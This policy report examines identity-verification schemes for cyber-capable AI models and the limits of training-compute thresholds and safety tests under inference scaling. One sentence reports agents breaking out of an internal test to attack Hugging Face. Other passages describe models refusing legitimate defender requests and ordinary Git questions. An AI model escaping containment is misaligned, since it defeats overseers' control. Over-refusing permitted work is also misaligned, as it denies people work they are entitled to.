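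Narrow checks also turn away fewer honest people. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are criminals, and a check stops 90% of criminals but wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. Applied to all customers, it stops 90 criminals and refuses about 10,000 honest people. If only 20,000 customers, including all the criminals, ask for advanced security work, checking only those 20,000 still stops 90 criminals but refuses about 200 honest people.

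### How OpenAI decides whom to trust

In April 2025, OpenAI began its broadest scheme, which asks organisations to verify themselves before using some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says a business may have to supply its registration details and prove that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk. Individuals show a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Those who fail keep the access they already had. The guide lists no extra monitoring of organisations that pass.

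OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they were cybersecurity defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. In August it reorganised the scheme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced work such as developing attacks to test a system. Defenders had complained that models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

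OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced cybersecurity requests in each tier at launch. These requests included bypassing a login and chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
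| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval made almost no difference to these requests, though it removes filters that hinder more routine defensive work. The check for Red approval, which normally only organisations can apply for, therefore matters most for preventing serious attacks. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, requires a further approval, and organisations that use it through OpenAI's programming interface must connect from approved internet addresses.

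Individuals who want Blue must be adults, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Both tiers allow work only on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and users can't resell access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI monitors use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites officials who said GPT-6 Cyber checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

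An individual who removes the security key or switches to an ineligible plan can lose access. OpenAI reviews any new application from scratch, and its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Since October, security teams and individuals have been able to apply through the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

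| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business records, description of work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing work | Authorised attacks on ordinary systems |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |

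A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

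To monitor Mythos use, Anthropic keeps records of it for 30 days by default, though some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. An organisation that uses the programme to serve customers without permission risks removal, and one that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it corrects the problem.

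Large customers outside the programme can also use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. Anthropic has started to approve outside products that work on a similar principle, in which the customer can't direct the model or see its raw output. Because the provider controls the task, it can share some of the benefit with people it hasn't vetted.

### Lessons from banks, and the law on cloud providers

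For decades, banks have confirmed who their customers are, watched for unusual transactions and reported suspicious ones to the authorities. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report.

AI companies have a harder task than banks. A bank can see how much money moves and between which accounts, but an AI company may receive the same request from a hospital's security team and from a criminal planning to attack the hospital. Banks also follow rules set by law, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own, so a customer refused by one AI company can try another with looser standards.

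Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) argues that these companies could also check inference customers, but with more difficulty. Someone who trains a large model is an identifiable customer with one long job, whereas inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. A company that rents out bare chips may not know which model its customer is running.

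No general duty to check the identity of high-compute customers seems to exist yet. The main regimes in Ansari's survey of September 2026 were the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and a voluntary British code, and none attached any obligation to inference. The survey covers rules based on training compute, so it may have missed duties elsewhere in the law. The November export rule comes closest, because it requires chip suppliers to ask foreign data centres about their customers, but it does little about a criminal who rents a few chips in the United States.

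### What defenders gain

Without a way to tell defenders from attackers, a provider has to refuse both or help both. The best evidence for identity checks concerns what honest users can do with the access they get. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Similar reviews had previously taken a larger team months.

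The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. Anthropic expects the human work of confirming flaws to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

Identity checks may also deter some criminals. A person planning an attack would probably hesitate to show a passport, and might give up or use a weaker tool. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of criminals who never apply.

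If someone misuses a model anyway, a verified name and a record of requests can help investigators find them. But if the provider keeps records for only 30 days, a company that discovers a break-in after 45 days may be too late to use them, unless the provider had already noticed something and kept the relevant requests. An organisation exempt from data retention would leave even less evidence.

### Who can get past the checks?

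Identity checks are better at confirming who someone is than what they intend. Criminals can use false identities, and well-funded states can obtain credentials that look genuine. An approved employee can also turn to crime.

Thieves may also take over an approved account. Security keys make this harder. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access. API keys are the passwords that programs use to reach a model. An intruder who controls an approved user's computer could still be hard to distinguish from that user.

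An attacker might divide a project among several accounts or providers so that no single request looks dangerous. Each provider would see only its own part. Providers could compare suspicious activity, but that would mean sharing information about many innocent customers.

Ansari's assessment is similar. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None is adequate when a highly capable state runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

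Open-weight models are the biggest limit on identity checks, because nobody has to apply to use them. In July, these models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a check on a closed model gives months of protection against most attackers and less against those who spend heavily on a single target. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

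Identity checks on customers can't prevent harm by the developer's own systems either. In July 2026, with no customer involved, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

The figures above don't count attacks that identity checks prevented. OpenAI's completion rates measure how much a model will do for an approved user, and the 129,000 flaws are what defenders found. OpenAI judges its own scheme in *Request Daybreak Access*, which says that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" together with other safeguards.

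With the provider's consent, an independent team could test the identity checks by applying with false credentials and counting how many applications succeed. Providers could also publish how much confirmed misuse comes from verified accounts and how much from unverified ones. These figures would still not include criminals who moved to open-weight models.

Identity checks seem most likely to stop people with little money and few skills, the group Leicht had in mind. They are much weaker against states, which have the most money to spend on inference and the best means of passing or avoiding a check.

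### Who pays for the checks?

Every approved user gives up some privacy. Individuals hand over identity documents, and the provider may keep their prompts, including any details of weaknesses in their employer's systems. Ansari notes that privacy is a bigger problem for inference than for training, because checking each request reveals much more about a person than checking each training run.

Independent researchers have fewer options than companies. Both providers normally limit individuals to the lowest tier, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who develops test attacks alone, for example to earn a bug bounty, may therefore have to rely on weaker models even if they have an excellent record.

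The screening also blocks harmless requests. The blogger Helton (2026) writes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude blocked a question about configuration options in Git, a tool programmers use to manage code. Anthropic has since reduced such interruptions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1.

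Mistakes in the identity check are harder to correct. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI refused them even though they had passed its identity check. In another, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer says the system locked them out because their Taiwanese ID was in Chinese and their account was in English. These two unverified complaints don't show how common such errors are. But OpenAI has admitted one fault, after which it removed some individuals' Blue access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

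Users outside the United States face further barriers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Anthropic extended access to India in June. An electric utility abroad that wants Specialized Access must still accept a review involving the US government, and it may be reluctant to do so if its application describes weaknesses in its country's grid.

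Private companies largely make these decisions. An applicant refused by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, but neither company describes an appeal to anyone outside it. Both also sell security products, so they may be vetting some of their competitors. An outside body could hear appeals and check whether similar applicants receive similar treatment, though this would slow decisions that defenders often need quickly.

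### Surveillance or misuse prevention?

Leicht predicted that the conditions that help providers prevent misuse would also tempt governments to watch AI users more closely. If every top-quality answer has to come from a large cluster, a government needs to control only a few sites to see or block what people ask. Such surveillance would also be easier to justify, because for a time it might prevent misuse.

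He expected that time to be short. As costs fall, people can get the same results without a large cluster, but governments rarely give up surveillance powers. Lawmakers could therefore end up with a lasting system that monitors ordinary users but no longer stops criminals. He also warned that lawmakers might make the opposite mistake and feel safe enough to write broad exemptions for open models into laws meant for later risks.

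So far, events fit only part of this prediction. Companies run the checks, and people who use AI for everyday programming or writing don't need to join the cybersecurity programmes. The US government takes part in Anthropic's top tier, which admits at most 25 users per organisation. This is far from general surveillance, although a government could later demand the records that companies have collected for their own purposes.

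Supporters of checks can also reply that removing them wouldn't necessarily give users more freedom, because providers that couldn't verify anyone might refuse to help everybody with advanced security work, as GPT-5.6 Sol nearly does for ordinary users. This argument is strongest for a narrow check on a dangerous subject, and it doesn't justify identifying everyone who buys a lot of inference.

Technical changes could ease the conflict. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on requests stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so the customer doesn't have to hand over a lasting copy. But an organisation suspected of misuse would then be holding the evidence against itself.

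None of this answers Leicht's point about powers that outlast their usefulness. Lawmakers could address it by making any power to inspect requests expire unless they renew it, and by requiring evidence at each renewal that open models still can't do what the restricted ones can. Given the gap measured in July, that would mean reviewing the restrictions on a model within about seven months of its release.

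## Do rules and safety tests based on training compute still work?

Most AI safety laws use training compute to decide which models or developers to cover. If users can make a model more capable later by spending more on inference, these laws may leave out models they ought to cover. Safety tests may also pass models that become dangerous at a larger inference budget.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

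For years, models became more capable in fairly predictable ways as developers trained them with more compute. Ord explains that regulators could therefore use training compute as a proxy for performance. They could set a threshold that covered a handful of systems with significant or uncertain capabilities and exempted most of the industry.

A developer can also calculate training compute in advance. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, give the usual rule:

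training compute = 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, so its developer would know before training began that it would cross the EU's threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act relies on developers knowing this in advance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained.

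| Rule | Training compute | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers have transparency duties, the heaviest only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers had to report to the government |
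| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A ban on the training run |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to superintelligence development until it can be done safely. Its proposed treaty would also require approval for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

The EU can make exceptions to its training compute threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk.

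But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Pinsent Masons notes that the Act obliges the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that included a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

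Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model from late 2023 with about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP two and a half years later. The threshold would therefore have become a much weaker indicator of capability even if nobody had spent more on inference.

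### Could a small model match one a thousand times larger?

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> when it uses 10,000 times more inference. The first figure is a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption, and the second is 100 times that amount. Ord expects people would at first use this much inference only for a few important tasks, which would keep the total cost down.

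Ord's exchange rate is plausible. He cites Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that ten times more inference helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Four such tenfold increases would be worth 81 to 10,000 times more pre-training, a range that includes Ord's thousandfold gain. It is less clear that the exchange holds over four increases. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says it works only within a limited span, often a few factors of ten.

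Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau where extra compute no longer helps, but he says companies are finding ways to use more inference before performance levels off. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model keeps improving over the whole range.

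The best-known model to fall below the EU's threshold is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi estimates its training compute at about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. R1 still matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1, which is good evidence that a strong model can fall below the threshold. It is weaker evidence for Ord's mechanism, because o1 also reasons at length, so inference alone can't explain how R1 caught up.

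### What the benchmark data show

Ruiloba Portilla tried to estimate the exchange rate from published test results. He did the work on a MIRI fellowship, and MIRI had an interest in the answer because its treaty depends on training thresholds. He combined benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

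Models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million. These counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 10<sup>1.4</sup>, or 25, times as much inference.

However, 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 10<sup>1.16</sup>, and he doesn't explain the difference. On the long-document test, models with less training needed about ten times as many tokens. So the true rate could be well below 25.

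Ord's example requires cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000. That would take about 16,000 times more inference if each tenfold cut requires 25 times more, or about 3,000 times more if each requires 14 times more. His figure of 10,000 is between the two, so the data roughly support it, provided inference can keep replacing training over that whole range.

A model trained with less compute probably can't catch up on these benchmarks by using more inference, because he found plateaus in every period. Models with more training compute also did better at any given inference budget. So a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model would probably plateau long before it matched a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP one.

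On most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, although the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. A regulator who relied on these plateaus would therefore have to keep measuring them.

Ruiloba Portilla's results count against Ord's stronger claim about thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. They fit his later report, which says that thresholds may need adjusting but not necessarily abandoning. Both authors expect the most capable models to need a lot of both training and inference.

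### How far to trust the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla calls the shortage of data his main limitation. Most of the benchmarks test science, mathematics or other subjects with checkable answers, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. His groups are also broad, so models from two groups that start a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by as little as 3-fold or as much as 32-fold.

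The averages also compare different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. A group with very high token counts may contain models that use more tokens than they need, which could make a plateau appear too early. Models with more training compute may also have benefited from better training methods, in which case some of the advantage attributed to compute comes from those methods.

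Token counts overstate the extra inference compute needed to make up for less training, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for one inference grows with the square root of training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as much compute per token. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times as much compute, and 25 times as many would take about 8 times as much.

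Finally, the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, which may be its most important omission. Villalobos and Atkinson found in 2023 that inference compute can replace the most training compute when a model can make many attempts and a program can check them with little computation. The table gives their estimates, and the last column applies them to the ten-cent answer priced earlier.

| Kind of task | Saving in training | Extra inference | New cost of a ten-cent answer |
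|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold | $1 to $10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or work that splits into easier parts | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold | $10 to $100 |
| Coding and formal proofs with cheap checks | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1 million-fold | $10,000 to $100,000 |

Ord's thousandfold gap appears only in the last row, and closing it takes 10 to 100 times more inference than he supposed. Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect many economically important tasks to belong in that row. Their study also covered older systems, such as the programming model AlphaCode, and came before companies began training models to reason at length.

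Some dangerous tasks probably belong in that row. An attacker can run a program thousands of times against a copy of the target software and see at once whether it breaks in. Someone designing a pathogen can't check the design that way without a laboratory. A training threshold is therefore more likely to miss a model that is dangerous for hacking than one that is dangerous in biology.

Training-compute thresholds still work as a rough filter for the models most likely to be dangerous, but falling below one is poor evidence that a model is safe. To allow for a tenfold gain from inference, a regulator would have to lower the EU's threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This would cover many more models, and tens are already expected to exceed the current threshold.

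### A test result holds for one budget

Safety tests have a similar weakness, because a model's score depends on how much inference the tester allows. Caparelli Piochi notes that a smaller model reasoning at length can outperform a model 14 times its size at standard settings. A score from a short test is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do in a longer test.

Suppose a developer tests a model on a simulated cyberattack and adds safeguards only if more than 10% of runs succeed. The success rates below are invented. The costs are based on 85 cents per million tokens, about what Claude Opus 4.5 cost in AISI's network test.

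| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate | Result | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.85 | 2% | Passes | $43 |
| 10 million | $8.50 | 8% | Passes | $106 |
| 100 million | $85 | 30% | Fails | $283 |

The same model passes the safety test at 10 million tokens and fails it at 100 million. A tester who made only ten of the shortest runs would have an 82% chance of never seeing the model succeed.

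The pass at the smallest budget is also misleading because an attacker can make many short runs. If the attempts are independent, 35 short runs would cost about $30 and have a 51% chance of at least one success. If short runs keep failing for the same reason, only longer ones will work. The tester can't know in advance which is true, so a good test has to vary both the length and the number of runs. A safety rule could then be based on the chance of success for a given total spend, such as $10,000 on one target.

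### The budgets testers use

The tests described earlier follow no common standard. AISI sets a token limit, Epoch AI set a $300 limit for each Erdős attempt, METR spends until results stop improving, and Anthropic mostly reports scores at the highest effort setting.

Each approach can miss some of what a model can do. A fixed limit may stop a run just before it succeeds, as would have happened with the problem that GPT-6 Astra solved for $405. METR's method avoids an arbitrary limit, but a plateau depends partly on the software that controls the agent, so a user with better software might get past it. Testing at the highest effort setting makes one agent reason for longer, but it doesn't show what a thousand agents could do together.

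A test's token budget can determine whether a safety rule applies to a model. In AISI's cyber study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best model could do from two hours to 14. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could do eight-hour cyber tasks, this model would need them only if tested with the larger budget.

Larger token budgets quickly make testing expensive. AISI's set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, uses at most 875 million tokens if each attempt is limited to 2.5 million. That costs about $740 at the price above. Raising the limit to 50 million would raise the maximum cost to about $14,900 per model. The actual cost would be lower because successful runs stop early, but it would cover only one set of cyber tests with one version of the agent software.

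A government can afford that more easily than a university can. Testing 30 models this way would cost at most about $450,000. Finding people to design the tests and interpret the results may be harder than finding the money.

### Adding inference to the existing rules

The simplest reform is to keep the training threshold and make developers consider inference when they assess a model's risk. The EU already does this to some extent. Ord writes that its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what the AI Act requires for the most advanced models, tells developers to account for inference compute.

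The European Commission could check their work by repeating the tests. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 models crossed the threshold, the unit would have little more than one person per model.

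The larger problem is that the Code's requirement applies only to models the Act already classifies as the most advanced, so it does not cover Ord's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model unless the Commission designates it. The requirement is also weaker for open-weight models because, even if the developer tests them with a large budget before release, anyone can later run them with a larger budget or better agent software.

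Ord suggests that rules could instead cover every model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, that has had further training for heavy inference. Developers' training records and cloud companies' bills could help regulators check this. But leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold might become the only one that mattered. Ord warns that the rule would be more complicated and blur a clear boundary. Someone could also download an open-weight model that wasn't covered and add the further training themselves.

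### Regulating capabilities directly

A law could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things. Ord favours relying more on tests of capability, provided they allow for a large inference budget. He says the EU could do this under the Act as it stands, because the Commission can designate models by capability, while California couldn't under SB 53.

Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could verify the results, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly, including with its safeguards off. Open-weight models are easier to test because a tester can download one and run it at any budget, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

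Testing every model at a large inference budget would be impractical, so training compute is still useful for choosing which models to test first. Regulators could also prioritize models that score unusually well for their size, which would catch some models below the compute threshold.

Capability rules also work only if someone has designed a test for the relevant danger. A model could pass every cyber and biology test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test for. A training threshold avoids this problem because it covers a large model whatever its abilities. The EU has the legal basis to use both, but LexisNexis reports that the Commission has made further work on its systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026.

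### Declaring a maximum budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice. Providers would declare the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call to the model and test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. For high-risk uses, they would also keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

The declaration would be fairly easy to check. A provider could sign a technical specification that states the limit, and auditors could compare it with detailed usage logs. The auditors could also repeat the capability tests at the declared maximum, so the developer couldn't pass by testing at a much smaller budget than it sells.

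But a limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task. If a provider allowed 100,000 reasoning tokens per call, an agent that made 400 calls could use 40 million. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make the problem worse and that tests of single calls miss what agents can do. A useful declaration would also have to cover the number of calls and agents used for one task. Even then, a customer could divide a task between several accounts.

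The poster exaggerates when it says that agents' total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes three times as much computation per token as inference. An agent would therefore have to process 30 trillion tokens to match the training compute of a model trained on 10 trillion. That is 300,000 runs of 100 million tokens each, which is possible for all of a model's customers together but hardly for one task.

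Records of the text a model writes while reasoning may not show what determined its answer. Caparelli Piochi accepts that making these records reliable is an open research problem, so his claim that none of the three reforms needs a research breakthrough seems too optimistic about record-keeping.

He proposes that developers of open-weight models state a budget in the documents published with the weights. That might help a careful user, but it wouldn't restrain anyone else. He also acknowledges that declared budgets miss distilled models, which can perform well without much inference. For those, he suggests that developers disclose the sources of their training data.

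### Monitoring inference itself

Regulators could also set rules for inference as it happens. Ansari's survey of 20 ways to do this rates how close each one is to practical use, based on four large providers. Five examples show the range:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens | In use at all four providers |
| Limiting how many requests or tokens a customer can use | In use at all four providers |
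| Running the model on secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer | Two to three years away |
| Attaching a mathematical proof of the computation to each answer | Five to ten years away |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative |

Providers already count tokens to bill customers, so a regulator could ask for each customer's total fairly soon. A regulator could also restrict large inference budgets without new equipment, because providers can already adjust usage limits. However, the regulator would be relying on the provider's own counts. An auditor could compare those counts with the provider's bills and chip capacity, but independently proving what ran on the chips would require the methods that are still years away.

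Ansari rates 13 of the 20 methods as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with a state's resources. This drop matters because a state could also afford the largest inference budgets.

A fixed threshold for inference would go out of date too. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the tokens needed for the same score fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months. A rule that applied above 10 million tokens would have covered the older model's run but not the newer model's equally good one. Ansari warns that any method that identifies powerful AI by how much computation it uses will become less effective in this way.

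All this depends on a provider that regulators can reach. Some networks split a single request among computers in several countries, so no one operator sees the whole job. Ansari notes that when people run open-weight models on their own machines, there is no shared system to monitor. Without such a provider, technical checks are possible only on the chip.

Some proposed hardware checks would distinguish training from inference by the pattern of activity on the chips, which would help enforce a limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that those patterns may become harder to tell apart as training and inference become more alike. It describes a chip-security design called FlexHEG that could prove certain computations had not taken place, but FlexHEG is at an early stage. Even if it succeeded, it would not cover chips that people already own.
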